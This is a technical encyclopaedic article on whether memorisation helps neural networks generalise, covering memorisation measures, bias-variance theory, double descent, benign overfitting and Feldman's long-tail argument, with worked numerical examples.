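# Memorisation as scaffolding for generalisation in neural networks

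## What memorisation means and what is claimed for it

In machine learning, memorisation is the information a model has about a particular training example only because that example was in its training data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) note in their survey *SoK* that courses often teach memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Many researchers also see it as a sign of overfitting, which means fitting the training data in a way that worsens performance on new data. Others argue that memorisation can also improve a neural network's performance on new data. Researchers dispute how often this happens and whether memorisation causes the improvement or only accompanies it.

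In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented facts, such as that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. Each fact appeared only as a string of two names with a meaningless symbol between them, which the model memorised through repetition. They then briefly trained the model on ordinary questions, such as who somebody's mother is, about some of the people. After that, the model also answered ordinary questions about the other people, whose facts it had seen only as memorised strings.

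The training set is the data that the learning procedure adjusts a model to fit. A held-out set is data that experimenters keep out of training so they can measure the model's accuracy on new examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two accuracies, so a model with 99% on its training set and 80% on held-out data has a gap of 19 points. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. If the training set has 1,000 examples and each update of the model uses ten of them, an epoch takes 100 update steps.

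Language models learn in stages, as Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*, a second survey. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of documents such as web pages and books. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often prompts paired with the desired responses. Wu and colleagues used models that were already pretrained.

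Generalisation means correct performance on cases absent from training, but experiments differ in which cases they test. Held-out accuracy normally measures performance on new examples from the same distribution as the training set. The Gene Finley case concerns new phrasings of stored facts. Other experiments test new combinations of familiar pieces, or a new task. Memorisation might help with one of these and not with another.

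### How researchers measure it

The definition at the top of this page is a counterfactual: it compares a model with the one that would have existed without the example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned it into a number, the memorisation score:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ is the example and $y_i$ its label, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example, and $h$ is the trained model. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Suppose the example is an odd photograph of a dog. If 95% of models label it correctly when it is in the training set and 20% do when it is not, its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman suggests counting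 a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed value such as 0.5. An ordinary photograph of a dog might get 99% and 98%, a score of 0.01, so its label would not count as memorised even though nearly all the models get it right.

Averaged over the whole training set and over possible training sets, the score equals the expected generalisation gap, because its first term averages to training accuracy and its second to accuracy on an example that the model did not train on. More memorisation does not necessarily mean overfitting, since the gap can widen while the model gets better. If further training takes a model from 80% on training data and 70% on held-out data to 100% and 78%, the gap grows from 10 points to 22, but the model does better on new cases. Usynin and colleagues accordingly insist that memorisation and overfitting are distinct.

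Retraining a model once for every example is infeasible on a large dataset. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) instead trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. For any document, they could then compare the models trained on it with the models that were not, using the share of tokens each model predicted correctly from the true preceding text. The resulting scores are averaged over many runs, so they describe the training procedure rather than any single trained model.

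*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses a method from econometrics to estimate memorisation in a single model. The method compares how much the model improves on a batch of training examples, starting just before the training step that uses the batch, with how much it improves on held-out examples over the same period. If the log-likelihood (a measure of how well the model predicts a text) rises by 5 on the batch and by 2 on the held-out examples, the method attributes the difference of 3 to memorisation. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount if training had skipped the batch. The result is an average for the batch, so it doesn't show how much the model memorised any single example.

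Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a model trained without a given string first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and later gets worse, as it starts to memorise other strings. Comparing this model late in training with one trained on the string therefore uses a baseline that has already worsened. Their stricter measure, contextual memorisation, uses as its baseline the best prediction that the model trained without the string made at any point in training.

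Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training sequence word for word, and it is much easier to test for. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts text as extractable if the model reproduces it when given the beginning of the training passage and made to pick the most probable next token at each step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

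A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by". A model may well continue with "John Doe", and the full sentence may well be in its training data, but John Doe is the stock placeholder name in English and a likely guess after many prompts.

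Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore require a matched comparison with text of the same kind that the model cannot have trained on, for example encyclopaedia entries written after its training ended. They score the training passage and $N$ such controls by how probable the model makes each one, and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

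If none of 99 controls reaches the passage's score, $\hat p$ is 0.01, which is good evidence of memorisation. When the prompt is an instruction to repeat a given text, the controls score as high as the training passages, so the test correctly supports no claim of memorisation.

Another approach measures stored information in bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) starts from compression. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction gives a shorter code. The paper then uses a reference model to represent general knowledge of such texts. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model alone and 30 with the trained model as well, the trained model stores 70 bits specific to that passage. The paper gives the example of a training text that contains the value of $2^{100}$, which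 has 31 digits. Thirty-one random digits would take about 103 bits, but a reference model that can do the arithmetic can predict these digits without the trained model, so a model that outputs them need not have memorised them.

A model's capacity is the maximum number of bits of arbitrary information that its parameters can hold. Morris and colleagues put this at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

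### When the measures disagree

Ghosh and colleagues use the example of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 written out in order. Many language models can continue this sequence without a mistake, so if it is in the training data, it passes the verbatim test. But a model would count just as well without that document, because it can learn to count from many other texts, so the memorisation score and the number of bits are both close to zero.

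A model may also be able to recite a text with a low memorisation score because the text is duplicated. If fifty websites have copied a press release, removing one copy from the training data leaves forty-nine, so each copy scores low. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "lingering completions" for passages that a model still completes word for word after being retrained without them. This can happen because the removal missed near-copies and short overlapping fragments, or because the text follows an easily guessed pattern.

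A text can also score high without being reproduced verbatim. Suppose a local news report occurs once in the training data. A model trained without it correctly predicts 15 of the 50 tokens in some stretch, and a model trained with it predicts 45. The score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is high, but the second model still gets five tokens wrong, so the report fails the verbatim test. *TRAP* (2026) concludes more generally that these measures are not interchangeable, even though they have a common core.

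The memorisation score is the safest of these measures for testing whether memorisation helps generalisation. Verbatim reproduction, measured without a matched comparison, reflects both memory and general skill at prediction. If it rises together with accuracy on new cases, the experiment may have measured the same skill twice.

### Harmless, useful in itself, or useful as preparation

People who defend memorisation make different claims for it. The most modest is the harmlessness claim, that memorisation need not reduce accuracy on new data. A single sound example would establish this, namely a model that fits every training example exactly, noise included (this is called interpolation), and does as well on held-out data as the best comparable model that leaves the noise unfitted. One example would not be very informative, though. A theorem or set of experiments that identifies the conditions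 under which exact fitting does no damage would be more useful, but it still wouldn't show that memorisation has benefits.

The coverage claim is that stored examples raise accuracy directly, because similar cases turn up later. A network that has stored one labelled photograph of a rare bird can use it to help classify the next photograph of that bird. Feldman expects this to matter because of the long tail, the many rare kinds of case that together make up a large share of a data distribution. The natural evidence for the claim is influence, which uses the same subtraction as the memorisation score but measures performance on a different example. If leaving the first bird photograph out of training lowers accuracy on the second from 80% to 30%, the first has an influence of 0.5 on the second.

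This test has two limitations. The held-out case must not be a near-copy of the stored one, because the network could then get it right by recalling the stored answer. Removing a photograph from the training set also removes whatever the network learned from it about birds in general, so high influence shows that the example mattered, but not that memorising it did. It would be more convincing to leave the photograph in, prevent the network from fitting it individually, and see whether accuracy on similar cases falls.

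The scaffolding claim is that memorising something first makes a different, later ability better or easier to learn. The Gene Finley case supports this only in part. Nobody disputes that the model can name an invented person's mother only if it has stored the name, since no other text gives it. People do dispute whether the rote phase also made it easier for the network to learn to answer ordinary questions.

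If someone deletes the stored material afterwards, the coverage claim predicts that the gain should disappear with it, while the scaffolding claim, at least in its pure form, predicts that the later ability should survive.

The main rival explanation is that longer training causes both memorisation and better performance. Wu and colleagues, for instance, compare models after 3, 6, 10 and 20 epochs of rote learning. The 20-epoch model has had more opportunity to memorise the list, but also nearly seven times as many update steps as the 3-epoch model. Those steps might have adapted it to the names or the data format in ways that would help later even if it had memorised none of the facts. Model size can confound the comparison in the same way, since a larger network may both store more and perform better.

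To rule this out, an experimenter has to train identical copies of one model on the same examples for the same number of steps, while varying something that makes one copy memorise more than another. The experimenter should check memorisation scores to confirm that this worked. All the copies then go through the same second phase of training and are tested on cases that appeared in neither phase. If the copy that memorised more learns faster or performs better at the end, training length cannot be the reason.

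It is not obvious how to vary memorisation under those restrictions. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, do it through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Theirs is a weighted mix:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{standard}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{sharpened}}$$

The sharpened part divides the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by a temperature below 1 (0.1 in the main experiments) before turning them into probabilities. This exaggerates the differences between the scores and puts extra pressure on the model to rank the true next token clearly ahead of the others. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it towards 1 adds pressure to memorise. Architecture, data and number of updates stay the same. Zhang and Emami use the term "memorisation pressure" because ordinary training already produces some memorisation, so setting $\alpha$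 to 0 does not eliminate it.

This comes close to the right kind of experiment, but it does not fully isolate memorisation. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 also introduces a factor of ten into the gradient of the sharpened part, and the gradient determines how each update changes the model. So although the copies take the same number of steps, those steps may differ in size and direction for reasons other than memorisation. The test cases are also held-out questions from the same benchmarks, so the design would need a second phase that teaches a different ability before it could test scaffolding.

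Another option is to compare repeated data with fresh data while fixing the total number of training steps (the update budget). Training on a hundred examples ten times takes as many steps as training on a thousand examples once. But the data differ, and the fresh set contains more information. If the model trained on repeated data still performs better, longer training cannot explain the result, but something other than memorisation might, such as the hundred examples being unusually good.

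## Why the bias–variance account expects harm, and when exact fitting is harmless

Statistics courses have taught for decades that a model fitting its training data exactly will predict new cases badly. This rule conflicts with the claim that exact fitting can be harmless. It comes from splitting a model's average error into parts, one of which tends to grow as the model follows its training data more closely. Nobody disputes the algebra of the split, but people disagree about whether the rule follows from it.

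### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that each label is $y=f^*(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f^*(x)$ is the true value for the input $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Different training sets produce different models $\hat f$. Averaged over training sets and over the noise in a new label, the squared error at $x$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(f^*(x)-\mathbb E[\hat f(x)]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(\hat f(x)-\mathbb E[\hat f(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

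The bias is the difference between the true value and the model's average prediction over many training sets. The variance measures how far the predictions from individual training sets scatter around that average. The last term is the noise in the new label, which no model can predict.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied this decomposition to neural networks in 1992. A small network is too rigid to fit a complicated function, so its bias is high, but its predictions change little from one training set to another. Adding hidden units lowers the bias and, on their account, raises the variance, because the network starts to fit chance features of its training set. If bias dominates at first and variance later, total error follows a U-shaped curve as complexity grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, describe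 the classical aim as finding the "sweet spot" at the bottom of the U. They also cite a textbook's corollary that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

Nearest-neighbour averaging shows where the harm from memorising comes from. It predicts a label by averaging the labels of the $k$ closest training examples. If the noise in those labels is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction has variance $\sigma^2/k$.

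Suppose some weather stations each report one temperature with a noise variance of 4, so a typical reading is off by about 2 degrees. We want to predict a second reading at one of these stations by averaging the first readings from the $k$ nearest stations, including the station itself. Suppose also that the average true temperature across the nearest 4 stations differs from the true temperature at this station by 1 degree, and that the average across the nearest 16 differs by 3 degrees.

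| $k$ | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.25 | 4 | 13.25 |

With $k=1$ the method memorises the station's stored reading and returns it, including its measurement error, which adds the full noise variance to the total error. Any other model that fits every reading exactly would also have an error of 8, or $2\sigma^2$, because it would return the same stored number. If the readings contained no noise, the three totals would be 0, 1 and 9, and memorising would be the best choice.

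When the new case is at a new place, averaging can also reduce bias. Suppose a village lies halfway up a hill, between a station at the bottom where it is 20 degrees and one at the top where it is 14, and the true temperature in the village is 17. Using a single station gives an error of 3 degrees even if its thermometer is perfect, while averaging the two gives the right answer. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, found this effect in a simulation with 100 training examples and five input variables. Up to about $k=10$, averaging over more neighbours reduced both bias and variance, so there was no trade-off between them, and $k=1$ was not the best choice even without noise. Curth traces the textbook intuition to the older statistical practice of measuring error on new labels for the old inputs, as in the table.

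### Networks that fit random labels

The textbook rule came into question when networks became large enough to memorise whole datasets and still predicted well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then trained the same networks again with every label replaced by a random one. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters for 50,000 training images, reached 100% training accuracy both times. It classified 86% of test images correctly after training on the true labels and 10%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. The random labels took only moderately longer to fit. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

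The average memorisation score equals the expected generalisation gap, so these figures imply an average score of roughly 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. The network could also have stored every true label individually, but it learned enough about the classes to predict most of them without doing so.

Theorists had hoped to explain good generalisation by showing that the model class, the set of functions a network can represent, is simple. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can fit under every possible labelling. If this number is small compared with the size of the training set, theorems guarantee that training accuracy will be close to accuracy on new data. They give no such useful guarantee for a class that can fit 50,000 images with random labels. The class is also the same whether the labels are true or random,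 so its complexity alone cannot explain why the network generalises in one case but not the other.

Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, doesn't explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and training on randomly cropped images. Together these raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%.

The experiment shows that networks able to memorise noise can still predict well. But when Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the networks fitted every label, including the random ones, and test error rose steadily with the share that was random.

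### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues measured test error as models grew well beyond the size needed to fit the training set exactly. One of their models classified images of handwritten digits by computing $N$ random functions of each image, called features, and adding them up with learned weights. They trained it on 10,000 images. As $N$ grew, the test error first followed the usual U-shaped curve. It peaked at $N=10{,}000$, where the model could only just fit the training data and classified new digits no better than chance. The error then fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U, a pattern called double descent.

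All the models past the peak fit their training data exactly, so exact fitting cannot by itself determine how well a model predicts. That depends on which exact fit the training procedure selects. With as many features as examples, generally only one set of weights fits, and it may contain huge positive and negative weights that cancel out only at the training points. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten data points. A model with 40 features needed weights with a scaled norm of about 695 to pass through all ten, while one with 4,000 features needed only about 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve.

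They found a similar peak in a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes. It occurred at about 40,000 parameters, the number of images multiplied by the number of classes. The phenomenon is older than deep learning, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to work by Opper and others in 1989.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error can fall while variance is still rising, so a test of the classical account has to measure both bias and variance. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measured both in deep networks on standard image datasets. Test error usually kept falling as the networks grew, and double descent appeared when the experimenters added label noise. This fits the weather-station example, in which storing labels harms prediction only if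 they are noisy.

### How weak directions absorb noise

Exact fitting can be nearly harmless even when the labels are noisy. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for a linear model with more parameters than examples, again taking the exact fit with the smallest norm. In benign overfitting, the model fits all the noise and still predicts almost as well as the best possible linear rule. The name is awkward because overfitting normally implies worse predictions, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, prefer "benign interpolation".

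The mechanism relies on features that hardly matter for prediction. Suppose each example has a few strong features, which carry the signal, and 10,000 weak ones that are each positive or negative at random. One training label is 3 too high because of noise. The model can fit this label by giving every weak feature a tiny weight with the same sign as the feature has in that example. All 10,000 contributions are then positive on that example and add up to 3. On a new example, about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, leaving an error of around $3/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.03$.

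More generally, with $p$ equally weak features, storing the noise of one training example adds a variance of about $\sigma^2/p$ to predictions on new cases, and storing the noise of $n$ examples adds about $n\sigma^2/p$. There is also the ordinary cost of estimating the weights of $k$ strong features from $n$ examples, which is about $k\sigma^2/n$. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues has the same form. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

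$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data in the $i$-th direction of the feature space, ordered from largest to smallest. The theorem treats the first $k^*$ directions as strong and gives a precise rule for choosing $k^*$. $R_{k^*}$ is an effective count of the remaining, weak directions. It equals their number if their variances are all equal and is smaller otherwise. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equal weak ones, the formula gives $0.01\sigma^2+0.01\sigma^2$, so fitting the noise adds very little error. With 5,000 equal weak directions, it gives $0.21\sigma^2$.

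The weak directions must also have little total variance compared with the number of examples. Otherwise the smallest-norm fit uses them to fit the signal too, as if the signal were a quirk of each training example. These requirements are hard to meet together. If the data have infinitely many directions and their distribution stays fixed as the training set grows, Bartlett and colleagues show that the variances must decline at almost exactly one rate. A variance of $1/(i\ln^2 i)$ in the $i$-th direction works, but $1/i^{1.1}$ declines too fast. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. It also depends on which norm is minimised. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that under other norms, whether exact fitting is harmless can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian.

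Ordinary neural networks don't seem to reach this ideal. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit:

| Type | Test error in the limit (regression) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest possible | networks whose training stops early; nearest-neighbour averaging with slowly growing $k$ |
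| Tempered | finite, but above the lowest possible | networks trained until they fit exactly; nearest-neighbour averaging with fixed $k$ |
| Catastrophic | infinite | regression at the double-descent peak |

To see where networks belong, they trained one to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. The more labels they flipped, the more errors it made on test images, and larger training sets did not eliminate this extra error. They also trained the same architecture on handwritten digits, either for one epoch or until it fitted every label. The one-epoch network was benign and the other tempered. The longer training involved many more updates, so this comparison doesn't isolate memorisation, but the result is what one would expect if storing wrong labels did moderate damage.

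Mallinar and colleagues reconcile this with the theorems on benign overfitting by noting that most of those theorems assume more dimensions than examples. In practice, the dimension of a task is fixed while the dataset can keep growing. Fitting noisy labels exactly is therefore harmless in some mathematical settings, but only roughly harmless in the networks people use.

### When a model has to fit below the noise

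Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, prove a stronger result for one kind of regression than that exact fitting is harmless. They ask how much prediction accuracy a method loses if its training error can't fall below a given level. They count a method as memorising if its training error has to be substantially below the noise level. This criterion is looser than the memorisation score because it doesn't measure memorisation of individual examples.

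Their simplest setting has $\gamma$ times as many features as examples, with $\gamma>1$. All the features have the same variance, and the signal has a total variance of 1. When the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is small, a method can predict as well as possible only if its mean squared training error is at most about

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2+1-1/\gamma}$$

With twice as many features as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002. A model that used the true weights would have a training error of 0.01, about fifty times the threshold. Once the training error is a few times above the threshold, the extra prediction error grows at least in proportion to the training error.

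A single label that combines a signal of variance 1 with noise of variance 0.01 illustrates the reason. The best estimate of the signal is the label divided by 1.01, or about 99% of the label. This leaves about 1% of the label unfitted, so the average squared residual is about 0.0001, far below the noise variance. A method that left a residual as large as the noise would have to discard a lot of signal too, because it cannot separate the two.

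So the fitted noise does no good in itself, and the method fits it only along with the signal. The theorem does not require an exact fit either. The best method here is ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the size of the weights and stops just short of fitting everything. The smallest-norm exact fit is almost as good. In the example, its prediction error is about 0.51, which is about 0.0004 higher than that of ridge regression. Most of this error is unavoidable because the examples cover only half of the directions in the feature space.

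The result also depends on the features having fairly similar variances. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) construct a regression with one strong direction and many weak ones, in which a good linear model has to fit its training data badly even though the labels contain no noise. In a version with a single training example, suppose the label is 1 and the example's squared length is 11,000, of which 1,000 comes from the signal and 10,000 from irrelevant features. The model's weights are a multiple of this example. If the model fits the label exactly, ten elevenths of its prediction comes from irrelevant features, which will differ in new examples. Its test error is 0.83, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. The best multiple for test error is about eleven times larger. It gets the signal nearly right and has a test error of 0.01, but it predicts 10.9 for the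 training label of 1, a squared error of 98.

The exact fit catches up as examples are added, but slowly. In one case Ranade and Sahai calculate, it needs 500 examples to reach a test error that the best linear model of this kind reaches with about 15. A single pass of ordinary gradient training with a large step size can find models that do nearly as well as that best model. Their proof covers linear models, and they show that a nonlinear method can avoid the problem. Their result doesn't contradict that of Cheng and colleagues, whose bounds become uninformative when the features' variances are very unequal. Together the two papers show that the best amount of fitting depends on the structure of the data, and that fitting examples exactly can be harmful even when they contain no noise.

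### Did the classical theory fail?

Some researchers conclude from these results that the classical theory failed. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls double descent a "striking departure" from the classical picture. Sterkenburg and colleagues defend a more careful version of this view, in which the classical theorems are still true but can't explain why networks that fit all their training data succeed. The theorems cover methods that use a simple class of models or give up some fit for simplicity, and these networks do neither. The theorems never implied that such networks must fail, because a method without a guarantee may still predict well.

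If 10% of training and test labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier has a test error of 10%. A network that fits every training label has no training error, so its generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it is trained on. No theorem that relies on the gap shrinking towards zero can apply to it.

Wilson takes the opposite view, that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The decomposition into bias, variance and noise is an identity, so it holds for both a straight line and a network that memorises everything. On this view, the mistake was to assume that a model with more parameters must be more complex and therefore have more variance. Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer because some models have both low bias and low variance. One example is a degree-150 polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher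 powers. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but if the data lie on a simple curve, it uses mainly the low powers and predicts well.

The alternative is to use an effective number of parameters, which counts only what the data determine. Curth reports that for the non-neural models in the study by Belkin and colleagues, plotting error against this number turns the double-descent curve back into a U. Past the peak, adding parameters made the fitted models less complex by this measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this analysis doesn't cover deep networks, though Wilson cites similar measurements for such networks.

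Wilson also argues that an old theorem accounts for the random-label experiment. Before seeing the data, one gives each possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's true error rate $R(h)$ satisfies

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is its error rate on $n$ training examples. If models with short descriptions get more weight, a model that compresses to $C$ bits has a $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ of roughly $0.69\,C$. Suppose that a network fits the true labels of 50,000 images and compresses to 10,000 bits. The bound puts its true error at no more than about 26%. A network that fits random labels in ten classes must store about 3.3 bits per image, or 166,000 bits in all. For that network the bound comes out above 100% and promises nothing. The number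 of parameters doesn't appear anywhere. Wilson cites an actual bound of this type that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations based on the simplicity of a single model, because a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, for example, have only one adjustable parameter but infinite VC dimension. Wilson's theorem connects a kind of simplicity to generalisation for any language chosen in advance. But its bound is useful only if the models that fit real data have short descriptions in that language, which the theorem cannot establish. Wilson relies instead on experiments, which suggest that both large networks and real-world data favour short descriptions. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* adds that some compression bounds still favour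 models with fewer parameters, although larger models generalise better in practice. According to Wilson, newer bounds improve as models grow.

Wilson is right about the decomposition. Nothing in these experiments contradicts it, and the networks that Mallinar and colleagues tested show the added error it attributes to storing noise. But Sterkenburg and colleagues also have a point, because the theorem doesn't explain why training finds models that compress well. The evidence does rule out the textbook inference that zero training error means poor predictions.

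### What the account leaves out

The bias–variance decomposition describes a model's error on a single task with one distribution of cases, and the classical theorems assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The scaffolding claim is about a second phase of training, often with different inputs and a different goal. One could apply the decomposition to the errors that remain after the second phase, but this would not show whether memorising something in the first phase had made the second easier.

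Random labels are an extreme case. A network trained on them does no better than chance on new images, which is the worst outcome under the bias–variance account. Yet *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that this training can help or hurt when the network later learns a different set of images.

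## How storing rare examples improves accuracy

The theorems on benign overfitting show that a model can fit every training example with little harm, but they don't give a reason to do so. Feldman notes that on the problems they cover, methods that don't fit the noise predict at least as well. Feldman's own theory explains why fitting every example can help. Many of the cases a model has to predict after training belong to rare kinds, and its training set may contain only one example of each. If the label of that example can't be inferred from the other examples, the model has to memorise it to predict later cases of the same kind reliably.

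### The cost of leaving an example unfitted

The theory models the data, in simplified form, as many distinct kinds of case, which Feldman calls subpopulations. In a collection of bird photographs, one kind might be herons in flight and another owls seen from behind. All cases of a kind have the same label. Each kind's frequency is drawn at random from a list of possible frequencies. The learner may have access to the list, but not to the frequency of any particular kind. It then receives $n$ random training examples. An example is a singleton if it is the only one of its kind in the training set.

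For every training procedure $A$, Feldman proves that

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E\big[\text{number of singletons that }A\text{ gets wrong}\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any procedure could reach with the same amount of data, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

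The formula averages the possible values of $\alpha$, the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. It weights each value by $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, the probability that a kind with that frequency appears exactly once.

The proof is short. A model's error is the total frequency of the kinds it gets wrong. Labels carry no information about frequencies in this world, so the learner cannot tell which singletons are more common, and each has an expected frequency of $\tau_1$. Every singleton the model gets wrong therefore adds $\tau_1$ to its expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

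Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Two sorts of rare kind make up 65% of cases, and the other 35% belong to a few common kinds that each appear many times.

| | Frequency 1/1,000 | Frequency 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 150,000 |
| Chance that a given kind appears exactly once | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of singletons | 184 | 150 |
| Share of future cases that these singletons' kinds cover | 18.4% | 0.015% |

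The learner has 334 singletons and can't tell which 184 of them matter. Their average frequency, $\tau_1$, is about 0.00055. Suppose there are two possible labels and the other examples don't help predict a singleton's label. A learner that guesses on all the singletons gets about 167 of them wrong, which adds 9.2 percentage points to its error. Memorising a random half and guessing on the rest adds 4.6 points. Memorising all 334 adds none, so it is the best policy even though 150 of the stored labels are almost worthless.

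The result depends on enough kinds having a frequency near $1/n$. If the 500 more frequent kinds did not exist and the common kinds took over their share, guessing on the 150 remaining singletons would raise the error by less than 0.01 points. Feldman proves a general version of this, so the theorem doesn't imply that memorising outliers always improves accuracy. But many real datasets have a long tail. The Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, is a standard model of such a tail. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and two labels, the lowest possible error is 8.5%, and a learner that guesses on the singletons has an error 4 points higher.

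This also explains why classical generalisation bounds are a poor guide here. A bound that holds for any set of frequencies has to hold even when no singleton is worth fitting. Someone who used such a bound to decide how much to memorise would fit none of the singletons, and in the example above would lose those 9.2 points.

### Noisy labels and new photographs

Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorising but may not eliminate it. Suppose a singleton's label has a 90% chance of being right and the only other label has a 10% chance. The learner should still memorise the given label, because failing to do so raises the expected error by $0.8\,\tau_1$. But if a kind has fifty training examples, the learner can infer the right label from the majority, and memorising the occasional wrong one reduces accuracy.

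In the simplified world, a later case of a kind is identical to the training example, so remembering the example's label is enough to answer the later case. Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so fitting the training set can't in itself improve accuracy on new ones. Feldman points out that one could change any model's answers on the exact training images only. The altered model would no longer fit its training set but would predict new images as well as before.

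To extend the theorem to photographs, Feldman assumes that a model's answer on one example of a kind tends to match its answer on new examples of that kind. This property is called coupling. Methods that copy the label of the nearest stored example have it by design, and Feldman shows that linear classifiers also have it when the data have many dimensions and the kinds differ enough from each other. Coupling was plausible for deep networks but still needed testing.

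### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang carried out the first direct test in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They estimated memorisation scores by training many networks, each on a random 70% of the images, an approach that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues later applied to documents. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. They also used these networks to estimate every training image's influence on every test image.

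About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random images lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, removing memorised images also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

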